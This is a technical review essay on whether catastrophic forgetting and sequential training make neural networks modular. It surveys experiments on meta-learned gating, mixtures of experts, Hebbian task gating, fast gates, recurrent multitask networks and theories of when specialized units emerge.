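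An average image activated 52.8% of ANML's feature units before gating and 5.9% after. If each image activated a random set of units, about 53% of the units active for one image would also be active for another before gating, but only 5.9% after. OML's features were even sparser in this experiment, with 3.9% of units active, but OML retained less, so sparsity alone can't explain ANML's retention. The gates may not fully explain it either, because the two systems also differed in their layers and in which weights the inner loop could change.

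Beaulieu and colleagues gate activity as well as learning because storing skills separately does not prevent them from producing conflicting responses. They imagine an agent with one network for playing chess and another for riding a bicycle. Even if learning in one never changes the other, the agent will do neither well when both control its muscles at once.

These experiments support the idea that pressure to retain can reduce the overlap between tasks, but they are weaker evidence for modules. Neither study measured structural modularity or used lesions to look for groups of units that serve particular tasks. In OML, 3.8% of the feature layer's 2,304 units is about 88. If a sequence of 200 characters used 88 units each, the average unit would serve between seven and eight characters. This looks more like many overlapping combinations of units than modules.

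The outer loop also depended on mixed data. In ANML, the 64 images used to check retention could come from any training character, including ones the classifier had not yet encountered in sequence. The network learned to cope with sequential training through a process that had access to all the tasks at once. Ordinary training that moves from A to B without returning to A has no such process.

Javed and White also tried using the outer loop only to choose good initial weights, and let the inner loop update the whole network. This did little to prevent forgetting. To reduce interference, the features had to stay fixed during the inner loop.

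### Competition between experts

Another way to divide tasks is to make parts of a network compete for training examples. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto introduced such a network in 1991, and Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, credits these systems with faster learning and less forgetting. Standard gradient descent, by contrast, tends to spread the processing of both tasks across the whole hidden layer, according to the work Bullinaria reviews. However, Flesch and colleagues did find some specialization under interleaved training, in 20% of their network's units.

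Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, describe a later version that combines several small networks, called experts, with a gating network. The gating network assigns each expert a number g, and these numbers are positive and add up to 1. The system's answer is the average of the experts' answers, weighted by g. During training, each expert's share of the correction is

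share = g e^(−error) / (sum of g e^(−error) over all experts)

where "error" is the expert's squared error divided by a scaling constant. With two experts, equal gates and errors of 1 and 4, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05. The better expert gets nearly all the correction and becomes better still on similar examples. The gating network's weights also change to bring each g closer to the expert's share, so this expert will have more influence next time.

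Jacobs and Jordan tested the system on images of nine objects in nine positions. The system had to name the object in the "what" task and report its position in the "where" task, and a signal indicated which task to perform. Two experts had hidden layers. The third had none, but it could still learn the easier "where" task. In every simulation, the third expert learned "where" and one of the other two learned "what". In a second test, six experts learned to control a simulated robot arm carrying different loads. They divided the work into light, medium and heavy loads, and the system learned faster than a single network.

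The experts specialize because one that starts slightly ahead gets more of the training. This specialization doesn't require forgetting or even sequential tasks. Competition could still reduce forgetting if a new task went to an expert that the old task didn't need. But if the old task's expert made the smallest errors on the new task, it would get most of the correction, and training could overwrite its old skill. This risk is greatest when the tasks are somewhat similar, as in the experiments of Lee and colleagues.

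Competition can also fail to separate tasks. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) points out that different assignments of tasks to experts often fit the data equally well. In practice, a task may end up spread across many experts, or a few experts may handle nearly all the tasks.

Separate parts aren't always the best solution, even when tasks interfere. Bullinaria simulated the evolution of networks that learned "what" and "where" tasks together. Evolution could vary how many of the 18 hidden units served one task or both. When networks trained on squared error, almost all the shared units disappeared. With cross-entropy, another standard loss, evolution produced completely non-modular networks, and these learned better. With 36 hidden units and squared error, modules evolved in some runs but not others.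 These simulations concern interference during joint learning, not forgetting, but they show that an outer loop may select against modules if the learning rule can handle interference without them.

### Task signals and blocked practice

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues wanted to explain why people do well under a schedule that causes plain networks to forget. They modelled an experiment in which people judged trees for two gardens. Some participants practised the gardens in separate blocks, while others switched between them unpredictably from trial to trial. Both groups then took a mixed test without feedback.

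The people who had practised in blocks scored higher (p = 0.022). As Flesch and colleagues point out in their review of continual learning, the test seemed to favour the other group, which had much more practice at switching gardens. That group erred mainly by applying the wrong boundary between good and bad trees, and often by mixing the two rules. Their accuracy suffered most on trees that belonged in one garden but not the other.

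To reproduce this pattern, Flesch and colleagues made two changes to the network that had learned about blurred spots. The first was a "sluggish" task signal, which carries over information from previous trials:

signal now = (1 − α) × current task + α × previous signal

With α = 0.8, the task signal is still 80% old task on the first trial after a switch, and about 11% after ten trials in the new block. The signal is therefore accurate for most of a long block, but when tasks alternate at random it usually mixes the two, and the network tends to learn a single compromise rule. This carry-over explains why interleaved practice hurts performance, but it does not prevent forgetting when tasks are blocked.

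The second change does reduce forgetting. After each gradient step, the network takes a Hebbian step, using a variant called Oja's rule:

change in weight = η × y × (x − wy)

Here x is the activity of an input, y is the summed input to a hidden unit, and w is the weight between them. The term wy keeps the weight from growing without limit. Because the inputs are centred on their average, the two task signals always have opposite signs. If a hidden unit is active during task A, its connection from A's signal grows stronger and its connection from B's signal becomes negative. Task B then pushes the unit's input below zero. This learned gating silences the unit, so training on B can't change the weights that feed it.

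With this step, the network kept its perfect performance on the first task after learning the second. Setting the gates by hand also worked, which supports the idea that gating caused the retention. The table shows how the two changes together reversed the schedule's effect on specialization.

| Share of hidden units that serve one task | Interleaved | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 20% | none |
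| Hebbian step and very sluggish task signal | under 1% | 41% |

The second row shows more specialization after sequential training than after interleaved training, as we would expect if forgetting pushed networks toward modules. But this specialization comes from the Hebbian rule rather than from forgetting. The rule links hidden units to whichever task signal is present when they are active, and would do so even if learning the second task did not interfere with the first. The specialization helps the network retain the first task, but as a side effect.

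The protection is also limited. The network forgot more as the blocks grew longer, although it still did better than ordinary training when their length doubled. The method also required a careful balance between the two learning rates. The Hebbian rule picks out the task signal only because that signal is the largest source of variation in the inputs. This was not the case with pictures of trees, so Flesch and colleagues had to apply the Hebbian step only to the connections from the task units. They tested only two tasks, and cite earlier work in which protecting more tasks required combining gating with weight protection.

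The human result doesn't hold for all kinds of learning either. *Meta-analysis of interleaved learning* reports a moderate overall benefit from mixing categories, though the benefit depends on the material and setting. The review by Flesch and colleagues cites benefits of varied practice for sports, foreign languages, mathematical concepts and recognizing painters' styles. Blocked practice may help most when two rules are unrelated and the learner must keep them apart. In the tree experiment, an ideal learner gains little by sharing knowledge between gardens.

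### Fast gates and returning tasks

Sandbrink and colleagues found that gradient descent alone can produce specialized parts if the same tasks keep returning and the network has fast gates. Their simplest network has two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, and two gates, c₁ and c₂. For an input x, the output is

c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

The tasks alternate in blocks, and the network never receives a task label. Both weights and gates learn from the current error, but the gates learn much faster. Penalties discourage negative gates and keep their sum close to 1. These penalties by themselves don't favour specialization, since two gates of 0.5 satisfy them.

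In the first few blocks, the network forgets because the weights in both paths move toward the current task's solution and then toward the next task's. Small differences between the paths gradually grow, because the path with the larger gate gets a larger correction to its weights, and a path whose weights suit the current task gets a larger increase in its gate. Eventually each path specializes in one task.

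Suppose path 1 has specialized in A and path 2 in B, and the task changes from A to B. The network still gives A's answer, and correcting this error means moving the output away from path 1's and toward path 2's. This lowers the first gate and raises the second. Because the gates adjust quickly, they remove most of the error by selecting the weights that already hold B, before the weights can change much.

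For paths that have fully specialized in a symmetrical way, Sandbrink and colleagues derived how much specialization the network loses during a switch. Let w be 1 when each path fits only its own task and 0 when the paths are equally specialized. Let c be the difference between the gates, which goes from 1 to −1 as the network switches tasks. Then

w² = 1 − ½ (τ_c/τ_w)(1 − c²)

where τ_c and τ_w are the time constants of the gates and the weights, and a smaller value means faster learning. In the main simulation these were 0.03 and 1.3, so w falls only to 0.994 halfway through the switch and then recovers. If the gates were no faster than the weights, w would fall to 0.71.

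With total training time held constant, longer blocks of training on one task led to more specialization, even though they also gave each task more time to overwrite the other. A version without fast gates and penalties had to relearn the tasks after every switch. The specialized network also learned new tasks faster when those tasks combined ones it already knew, so separate paths did not prevent transfer.

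This is the most direct example here of sequential training leading a network to separate its tasks. Forgetting causes a burst of error each time an old task returns, and switching between specialized paths removes that error faster than relearning does. The same might happen in a language model trained on the same documents in a repeating cycle. But nothing protects the network from forgetting task A when it first moves to task B, and if A never returned, retaining it would not help.

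The experimenters also built the two paths in advance, so the simulation explains how paths acquire different tasks better than it explains how paths arise. To address this, Sandbrink and colleagues trained a two-layer, fully connected linear network and gave the second layer faster learning and similar penalties. Groups of units in the first layer specialized in different tasks, and the second layer learned to select between them. They also added the gated layer to a pretrained image classifier that had to switch between two ways of labelling handwritten digits. After the first few switches, the classifier recovered quickly, while a version without the gates had to keep relearning. These are small systems with two or three tasks, and the image classifier learned most of its features beforehand.

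### When can forgetting shape structure?

The experiments and the mathematics suggest several conditions under which forgetting can push a network to separate its tasks:

- The old task has to affect something that training improves. It can return later, supply stored examples or count toward the score in an outer loop.
- Part of the network has to preserve a useful division while other weights change. OML and ANML freeze their features during later learning, and Sandbrink's network uses gates that change before the weights do.
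- The tasks have to conflict, or at least have answers that are hard to predict from one another. If their gradients agree, sharing weights improves both tasks.
- The network needs a way to tell the tasks apart. ANML uses the image itself, Flesch's network uses a task signal, and Sandbrink's uses the errors that follow a switch.
- Separation has to work better than other ways of retaining old skills. If activities can be negative, for example, tasks can use perpendicular directions while sharing every unit.
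- The schedule has to suit the learning rule. Longer blocks increased specialization in Sandbrink's network, but they increased forgetting in the network with Hebbian gates.

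## Does training on tasks in sequence make a network more modular?

In the small network that Flesch and colleagues trained on blurred spots, interleaved training produced some specialized units and sequential training produced none. Results from recurrent networks trained on more tasks conflict. One study reported that modularity was highest when a network learned its tasks step by step. Another found clear specialization when networks learned 20 tasks at once, and much less after sequential training with protected weights. But the two studies measured different kinds of modularity, and it isn't clear in either study that task order caused the difference.

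### Taking on tasks step by step

*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, a 2025 preprint, provides the most direct support for the idea that training on tasks in sequence makes a network more modular. The researchers trained recurrent networks on one cognitive task, several at once, or several incrementally. Networks that learned several tasks were more modular than networks that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Incremental learning led to the highest modularity. The incrementally trained networks also performed best after the researchers removed selected connections.

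The researchers also compared their networks with biological brain networks. Networks shaped by tasks resembled brains more closely than networks based only on spatial constraints did, particularly in connection lengths and in how often two neighbours of a unit are connected to each other. They conclude that brains are modular partly as an adaptation to learning complex tasks in succession, and not only to save wiring.

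The preprint's abstract gives no scores and does not define "incremental". With three tasks, the word could mean strict sequential training (A, then B, then C) or a cumulative schedule (A, then A and B mixed, then all three mixed). Under the cumulative schedule, the network keeps practising A while it learns B, so little forgetting can build up. Higher modularity would then be an effect of the curriculum, not evidence that the threat of forgetting creates modules.

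The incremental networks performed well, which makes a cumulative schedule somewhat more likely, because plain networks usually forget early tasks when trained in a strict sequence. But the researchers may instead have used a strict sequence with some protection against forgetting.

Even training on tasks in strict sequence could produce modules without any pressure to retain old skills. A large network might learn each new task in whichever units are idle, as the small student networks of Lee and colleagues did. Researchers can't tell this apart from an effect of forgetting by measuring only how modular the trained networks are.

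Sciety, a website that gathers public reviews of preprints, shows none for this one, so it may not yet have had any outside review.

### Growing connections instead of tasks

A related conference paper by Wu and Gu used interleaved training throughout, so it is not evidence about sequential training, although its title refers to "incremental multi-task learning". For each batch, the program drew a task at random from a set of up to 20. The set of connections did grow step by step in one of the two experiments.

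The other experiment varied the number of tasks and the number of recurrent units, with five runs for each combination. With 64 or 32 units, the modularity score Q had no clear relation to the number of tasks. With 25 or 16 units, networks trained on more tasks had a higher Q. At 16 units, networks trained on only three tasks scored well below the rest. Wu and Gu suggest that a network with few units becomes modular because modularity lets it reuse the same small circuits in several tasks.

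The small networks also performed worse on average, because they could not fully learn so many tasks. Q was therefore highest where learning was incomplete, and the experiment does not show that modular wiring helped. The result resembles one from Béna and Goodman, whose two-part networks specialized on shared inputs mainly when each half was too small to perform the whole task alone.

In the growth experiment, networks started with 84 units and no recurrent connections. The program added 10 connections every 500 batches until there were 800, about 11% of the possible number, which took about 40,000 batches. Control networks had 800 connections from the start. Some networks had randomly placed connections, some had mostly short ones (based on distances in the human cortex), and some combined the two rules. Under all three rules, the growing networks became more modular than the controls,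 on average over ten runs.

Under the random rule, growing and fixed networks end up with the same number of connections, placed at random. The difference in Q must therefore come from the sizes of the weights, since strong connections contribute more to Q than weak ones. In a growing network, the first connections train about 80 times as long as the last ones. This may make the weights very unequal, and unequal weights can raise Q by themselves.

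For example, a ring of four units with equal weights has a Q of 0 when cut into two neighbouring pairs. If two opposite connections become three times as strong as the other two, cutting the weak ones gives a Q of 2 × (3/8 − 1/4) = 0.25, even though the ring has the same connections. Shuffling the weights among a trained network's existing connections and recalculating Q would show how much of the difference this effect explains.

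Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, describe a more recent paper by Wu and others that again links modularity to task demands, network capacity and the growth of connections. The paper also reports that a network can learn better, particularly when its capacity is limited, if it keeps a modular pattern of connections from earlier training but starts again with new weights. This suggests that the wiring helps with new learning, but the result does not concern the retention of old tasks.

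Growth can also be combined with a curriculum. In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) gradually enlarged a modular network while training it on a memory task. The network trained faster, generalized better and withstood some disturbances better than an equivalent network without modules. But the modules were part of the design, so the experiment is evidence that they are useful and doesn't show what creates them.

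### Modules in a stream of stimuli

Gu, Mattar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks*, examined how modules change while a network learns to recognize recent stimuli. At each step, the network receives a pattern of 100 numbers and outputs whether the same pattern appeared exactly five steps earlier. Besides its trained weights, it has temporary weights that serve as its memory and change during the task by a Hebbian rule.

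They trained 120 of these networks, each with 120 hidden units, for 1,000 passes through 2,500 patterns. After every ten passes, they recorded the hidden activity on new patterns, divided the recording into 50 short windows and calculated the correlation between each pair of units in each window. By this measure, units belong to the same module if their activity is correlated, regardless of how they are connected. As training continued, the number of modules fell and modularity rose.

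Early in training, nearly all the units rose and fell together, and later most correlations were close to zero. When all units move in step, no distinct groups are visible, so part of the rise in modularity may occur just because this common movement weakens.

Within a single network, accuracy and modularity rose together. But when Gu and colleagues compared networks with the same amount of training, the more modular ones tended to be less accurate after the early stages. They suggest that strongly modular activity may limit how much a network can represent. Units also switched modules more often as training went on, but among well-trained networks, those with more stable modules tended to perform better.

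The paper calls the task "continual" because the stimuli arrive in an unbroken stream. There was only one task, which required remembering the pattern from five steps back, with no reward for remembering anything older. The experiment shows that activity can become more modular during learning, but it doesn't test whether training on several tasks in sequence has this effect.

### Twenty tasks at once

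The main opposing evidence comes from neuroscientists who trained recurrent networks on 20 short, interleaved tasks. Each network had 256 recurrent units. Each task had its own input unit to signal when it applied, and two other sets of inputs carried two kinds of information about the stimuli, comparable to motion and colour. In some tasks, the network had to respond towards a stimulus or away from it, with or without a delay. In others, it had to choose the stronger of two stimuli or decide whether they matched.

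The neuroscientists measured how much each unit's activity varied in each task, then grouped units with similar profiles. One network they examined closely had about 15 groups. Lesion tests showed that one group was important for responding away from a stimulus, and that two others were important for choosing the stronger stimulus, each using a different kind of information. Some groups served a process shared by several tasks, so the units were often divided by process rather than by task.

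Specialization was especially clear in two tasks that presented the same stimuli but required different answers. Each of the two stimuli had one strength in the first set of inputs and another in the second. In context 1, the network had to choose the stimulus that was stronger in the first set, and in context 2, the one that was stronger in the second. The units' fractional task variance had three peaks, corresponding to units that varied only in context 1, only in context 2, or about equally in both. Switching off the first group ruined performance in context 1 and left the other tasks intact, and switching off the second did the same for context 2. Without the shared group, the network did worse on every task in this family.

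The network's weights kept the contexts apart. Each specialized group excited itself and inhibited the other, and both excited the shared group. The signal for context 2 inhibited the group for context 1, and vice versa. Gradient descent on interleaved tasks therefore produced a form of gating, without any forgetting and without the Hebbian rule that Flesch and colleagues needed for sequential training.

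Not every network specialized like this. The neuroscientists trained 256 networks with different settings and compared those that learned all 20 tasks. The most important setting was the function that converts a unit's summed input into its activity. With softplus or rectified linear units, whose activity can grow without limit, more than 80% of the networks had more than five groups. With tanh or rectified tanh units, whose activity levels off, about 80% had only two, the fewest the grouping method allowed.

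This comparison is somewhat uneven because none of the simple recurrent networks with tanh or rectified tanh units learned all 20 tasks, so the results for those functions come only from a more complex type of network with gates. The rectified tanh results also qualify an earlier point about perpendicular activity. These units can't have negative activity, yet they rarely formed many groups, so preventing negative activity is not enough to produce specialization.

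### Sequential training with protected weights

The same neuroscientists trained other networks on seven of the tasks in sequence, with 400,000 trials per task. The networks first learned to respond to a stimulus immediately, then to respond after a delay, then to choose the stronger of two stimuli, and finally to choose according to context. The stimuli differed more clearly in strength than in the main experiment, because the networks had trouble learning the original versions of the tasks in sequence.

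To reduce forgetting, the neuroscientists used synaptic intelligence, one of the weight penalties that Ramasesh and colleagues tested on image classifiers. It resembles elastic weight consolidation, but it protects a weight more strongly the more its earlier changes reduced the loss on old tasks, relative to how far the weight moved. With the penalty, networks still performed the delayed response well after learning five more tasks, but they learned to choose by context much more slowly.

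Without the penalty, the fractional task variances for the two contexts again formed three strong peaks. With the penalty, most of the distribution was in a single peak around 0, with only small peaks at the ends, so these networks used mostly the same units for both contexts. The neuroscientists excluded any network that scored below 80% on either task. A network that ignores the context can reach only about 75%, so all the networks in this comparison had learned to take it into account.

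The networks with three strong peaks also trained in sequence, so the penalty, not sequential training, made the other networks less modular. In both conditions, the networks learned the two context tasks last, interleaved with each other. The comparison therefore shows how protecting weights changes the way a network represents two tasks it learns together. It doesn't show whether the network separates a new task from an old one, as we would expect if the threat of forgetting created modules. Testing that would require comparing an early task, such as the delayed response, with a late one.

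Another experiment suggests that the restriction on the weights caused the sharing. The neuroscientists trained networks in which only some connections could change, and most of their units also served both contexts. This is likely because a network with few adjustable weights can't build new specialized features, so it has to combine the ones it has. Lazy networks have mixed units for a similar reason.

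The neuroscientists also analysed recordings from the frontal eye field, an area of the prefrontal cortex, in two monkeys that had learned a similar pair of context tasks. The fractional task variances formed a single broad peak, more like those in the networks with protected or partly fixed weights than those in the other networks. The neuroscientists propose that evolution and early development produce specialized circuits for computations that many behaviours share. Adults learning a new task would rely on mixed units because they also have to preserve what they already know.

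The recordings may exaggerate how many neurons the two tasks share. Noise adds to the measured variance in both tasks and pulls the ratio towards 0. If a neuron's true variances are 0.9 and 0.1, and noise adds 0.5 to each, its ratio drops from 0.8 to (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4. The neuroscientists reduced the number of stimulus conditions from 36 to four to limit this problem. Some recordings also pooled several neurons, which can make specialized neurons look like one shared unit. By contrast, in the macaques described earlier that sorted animal pictures, far more neurons were active under a single scheme than under both. Neither study varied the order in which the animals learned their tasks.

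### What could reconcile the results?

The two sides of the debate mostly measured different things. Wu and Gu measured modularity in the wiring, while the 20-task experiments measured what units do. *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained on tasks like these form functional clusters, but that the clusters have no distinct spatial organization and do not coincide with strong recurrent connections. Networks with clear specialization might therefore have a low Q, especially if their groups strongly inhibit each other, as the two context groups do.

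Counting specialized units can also miss tasks that use separate directions. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* describes networks trained on 11 of these cognitive tasks. It focuses on two with little in common, responding away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The table shows the index of double dissociation for three ways of dividing the activity between the tasks.

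| | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units specialized for one task | 74% | 30% |
| Index when erasing groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Index when erasing perpendicular subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Index when the subspaces need not be perpendicular | 0.70 | 0.47 |

To find the subspaces, the researchers trained a transformation of the hidden activity so that each part contained enough information for its own task. The tanh networks have no modules by the unit-based test, and even a search for a better assignment of units raised their index only to 0.08. But their tasks are partly separate in activity space. The protected networks and the monkeys could be organized similarly, since the two contexts can share units and still use separate directions.

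How the networks retained old tasks could also explain some of the disagreement. In the image classifiers of Ramasesh and colleagues, synaptic intelligence left the tasks using overlapping features, while replay moved them into more nearly perpendicular subspaces. The shared units in the protected 20-task networks fit this pattern. If the incremental schedule in the 2025 preprint continued training on old tasks, it worked like extensive replay and might have encouraged separation, in which case the two results would not contradict each other.

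Adding connections during training might make a network more modular if new tasks arrive as it grows. The first task would have to use the early connections, while a later task could use new ones that no earlier task relied on. The tasks might then use partly separate connections, somewhat like the columns of a progressive network. In a network with fixed connections, the first task can spread across all of them before the second begins. This is a conjecture, and Wu and Gu's growing networks can't test it because they trained on all their tasks throughout.

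The studies also differ in network size. Wu and Gu found that wiring became more modular with more tasks only in networks of 25 units or fewer, and in the 2025 preprint the benefit of multitask learning was greatest when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. The networks trained on 20 interleaved tasks had 256 units, and their results were similar with 128 to 512 units. If limited capacity makes wiring modular, networks of this size may not show the effect. But they still specialized strongly, so functional specialization does not require a shortage of units.

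Varying these factors separately could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could train identical networks on the same tasks in strict sequence, cumulatively, and interleaved, with the same number of examples of each task, then repeat all three schedules in networks that grow new connections. If task order matters by itself, the schedules should give different results even when the connections are fixed. If the results differ only in growing networks, the new connections are a better explanation. Separate runs with replay and with weight protection would show how much the results depend on how the networks retain earlier tasks.

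## When do modules appear without sequential training?

If a network becomes modular when its tasks are interleaved, modules found after sequential training are weak evidence that the sequence caused them. The networks trained on 20 interleaved tasks did become modular, with clear groups of specialized units. Researchers have worked out several conditions that produce such groups, and none of them involves forgetting.

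### Contexts and the form of the input

*Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) studies networks that must apply different rules to the same stimuli in different contexts. For example, a shopper would choose a different banana for a snack now than for one tomorrow.

Each stimulus had nine binary variables. Three mattered for the decision, four were irrelevant, and two indicated which of two contexts applied. Each task had a random rule for each context, which sorted the stimuli into two categories by a weighted sum of the relevant variables. The networks had one hidden layer of 200 rectified linear units and learned between one and 20 tasks at once. The two contexts were equally likely on every example, so training was interleaved.

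Johnston and Fusi varied how the input encoded the nine variables. In "disentangled" input, each variable has its own direction in the input space, so the input is low-dimensional. In "unstructured" input, each of the 256 possible stimuli has its own direction. They also tried mixtures of the two.

They counted a hidden unit as specialized if its average activity was below 0.01 in one context but not in the other. To detect contexts that share units but use separate subspaces, they calculated

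subspace specialization = log (average overlap for other variables / overlap between contexts)

and set negative values to zero. The overlap runs from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). For a variable other than context, it compares the activity when the variable has one value with the activity when it has the other. If this overlap averages 0.8 and the contexts overlap by 0.2, the score is log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. The comparison is needed because in a completely unstructured code, every variable splits the activity into perpendicular subspaces, and context is nothing special.

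The results depended on both the input and the number of tasks:

| Input | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled | Separate units for each context | Separate units for each context |
| Unstructured | No separation by context | Separate subspaces, no specialized units |

Networks separate the contexts because their output units can only compute weighted sums of the hidden activity. Suppose ripeness determines the answer in context 1 and size determines it in context 2. No weighted sum of ripeness, size and context can follow both rules. If each context has its own hidden units, the output can learn each rule separately.

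The network could also split the problem by ripeness. A ripe banana is then right unless the context is 2 and the banana is small, and a weighted sum of size and context can express that. But this split may fail for a second task that depends on other variables, while the split by context works for every task. If each rule depends on just one of D relevant variables, the expected number of alternative splits that still work after T tasks is

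D × pᵀ, where p = 1 − ((D − 1)/D)² + (D − 1)/(2D²)

With three variables, p is 2/3, so an average of two alternatives remain after one task and 0.05 after ten. Subspace specialization rose with the number of tasks when the input was disentangled, as expected from this argument.

The number of specialized units, however, hardly depended on the number of tasks. Johnston and Fusi attribute these units to competition between two ways of learning. They trained some networks on only the disentangled part of a mixed input and others on only the unstructured part. In networks trained on the full input, specialized units began to disappear at about the point where learning from the unstructured part became faster than learning from the disentangled part. A weighted sum of unstructured input can already solve the whole task, so splitting the task is unnecessary.

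These explanations suggest that sequential training could make a network less modular. While the network trains on only one context, a weighted sum of the disentangled inputs is enough to solve the task, so training doesn't push the network to separate that context from another. This is consistent with the results of Flesch and colleagues, whose blurred-spot network developed specialized units only when its tasks were interleaved.

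Johnston and Fusi also trained networks on a third context after the first two. Modular networks learned it faster when its rules matched those of a familiar context, while unstructured networks tended to learn it faster when its rules were new. This is evidence about transfer, since the experiment measured how fast networks learned the new context and not how well they retained the old ones. A later version of the paper, *When and why modular representations emerge*, extends the claim from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour in general, but still only for low-dimensional input.

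### The range of the data

Modules can also save energy even when the task doesn't require them. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) analysed a linear network that encodes several variables in its hidden units and must recover them exactly. Hidden activity can't be negative, and the network minimizes its energy, the sum of its squared activities and squared weights. Dorrell and colleagues call the result modular if each hidden unit depends on at most one variable.

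Each unit needs a constant term to keep its activity from going below zero, and larger constants use more energy. The paper compares the constants that separate and mixed units need for two uncorrelated variables centred on zero. Suppose x and y each take the values −1, 0 and 1, with all nine combinations equally common. A separate code uses the units x + 1 and y + 1, so the squared constants add up to 2. A mixed code rotates the x and y axes by 45 degrees and uses (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, each plus a constant. The rotation changes neither the total squared weights nor the total variance of the activity, so only the constants affect which code uses less energy.

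Both x + y and x − y can fall to −2, so each mixed unit needs a constant of √2. The squares of these constants add up to 4, which is more than the total for the separate code. Without the four corner combinations, where both variables are at an extreme, the sum and difference fall only to −1. The constants then shrink to 1/√2 and their squares add up to 1, which is less than the total for the separate code.

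The variables are uncorrelated with or without the corners. Removing the corners makes them dependent, since y must then be 0 whenever x is 1 or −1. But independence does not determine whether separate units are more efficient. If the corners return as rare combinations, x and y are still dependent, yet separate units are more efficient again because the mixed units need their large constants back.

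The general condition also takes correlation into account. Measure both variables from their averages, and choose their signs so that the lower extreme is at least as close to the average as the upper one. Let m and n be the distances from the average to the lower extremes of x and y, and let C be the covariance, the average of x times y. The optimal units are separate if and only if, for every pair of nonzero weights u and v,

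(lowest value of ux + vy)² + 2uvC > (um)² + (vn)²

With u = v = 1, the condition becomes 4 > 2 when the corners are present, and 1 > 2, which is false, when they are missing. Dorrell and colleagues also express the condition geometrically. In this example, the outline of the data must enclose a circle of radius 1. The full set of combinations forms a square that encloses this circle, but removing the corners leaves a diamond that does not.

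In one test by Dorrell and colleagues, removing a single data point switched the optimal code from separate to mixed. Their theory assumes that the network recovers every example exactly, so even a very rare combination can affect the optimal code. When they allowed small errors, combinations that were rare enough no longer affected it.

Nonlinear networks followed the same general pattern. Some were given an image with one lit pixel and trained to identify which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When all combinations of region and position were equally common, networks with nonnegative activity and an energy penalty represented region and position in separate hidden units, but networks without these constraints did not. Units became much more mixed when corner combinations were removed than when a similar amount of statistical dependence was introduced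 with the corners kept.

In another simulation, recurrent networks tracked an animal's position and its displacement from a reward. Rewards were in random places in some rooms and in one of two fixed places in others. The units for position and reward stayed separate as long as some rooms had random rewards, and became mixed only when every room had fixed ones. Dorrell and colleagues use this to explain why one experiment on rodents found neurons with a purely spatial code and another found neurons that mixed space and reward.

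### Modules for shared operations

In the 20-task networks, some groups of units served a process that several tasks shared. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) examined how such groups work in recurrent networks trained on 15 tasks of the same kind, in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They grouped the units in much the same way, but looked separately at each stage of a task, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it or responding.

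Here too, the groups largely corresponded to operations that tasks shared. For example, one group was important for responses based on memory, and another for responses made as soon as a stimulus appeared. To remember a direction, a network settled into one of a ring of stable states, each representing a different direction. Several tasks used the same ring. Two tasks that required remembering a category shared a pair of stable states instead. Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable patterns dynamical motifs.

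They then switched off groups of units in a network of 128 units. In six examples, the damage was mostly confined to tasks that used the relevant operation:

- Removing the group for delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, the network still processed the stimulus almost normally, but the remembered direction no longer reached the output.
- Removing a group for responding away from a stimulus made little difference to tasks that required responding towards it.
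- The other lesions targeted two kinds of stimulus information, memory for categories and memory for directions.

The boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, and for the two memory lesions Driscoll and colleagues combined neighbouring groups.

This kind of modularity doesn't necessarily protect old tasks. If a new task uses an existing operation, ordinary training may change the units that perform it and disrupt every other task that relies on them. Driscoll and colleagues avoided this after training a network on 14 tasks. They taught it to respond away from a remembered stimulus by training only the weights from a new task signal and freezing the rest. This signal is off during the old tasks, so learning could not affect them. Freezing the weights preserved the old tasks, while the shared operations helped the network learn the new one. It learned about as fast after training on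 just two tasks that contained the necessary operations as after training on all 14.

Networks trained on two interleaved tasks still shared motifs when Driscoll and colleagues made them almost ten times larger and removed the noise, so a lack of capacity did not cause the sharing. The activation function did affect whether the operations aligned with groups of units. They did with softplus units, whose activations can't be negative. Networks with tanh units, whose activations can be negative, organized the tasks in a similar way but spread the operations across shared units.

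Driscoll and colleagues describe the modular lesion effects as surprising because they used no constraints designed to produce modules. But they penalized both activity and weights in networks with nonnegative units, and these conditions favour separate units in the theory of Dorrell and colleagues.

### When separation has to be rewarded

In some networks, the units stay mixed even when the task has two independent parts. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to remember two bits. Each bit had one input to switch it on and another to switch it off.

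Tomoda and colleagues divided the units into two halves before training. In one condition, they added a penalty on the mutual information between the halves, which measures how much the activity of one half reveals about the other. A second network learned to estimate this quantity, and the main network learned to reduce it while performing the task.

All 20 networks in each condition learned the task, and errors did not differ significantly between conditions. Without the penalty, most units responded to both bits. A separability index, which is 0 if the halves relate equally to the two outputs and 1 if each half relates only to its own output, averaged 0.072 without the penalty and 0.623 with it. The index can be low even when units are specialized, because each half might contain some units for each bit. But a plot of individual units from a network without the penalty also shows that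 most responded to both bits.

The wiring changed less consistently than the activity. With the penalty, the modularity score Q for the two halves averaged 0.114, and it stayed below 0.1 in half the runs. In one of those runs, one half did almost all the computation while the other contributed mainly noise. This arrangement also reduces mutual information, without giving each half its own bit. In the other runs, activity separated before the wiring did. As in Béna and Goodman's experiments, structural modularity and functional specialization did not always occur together.

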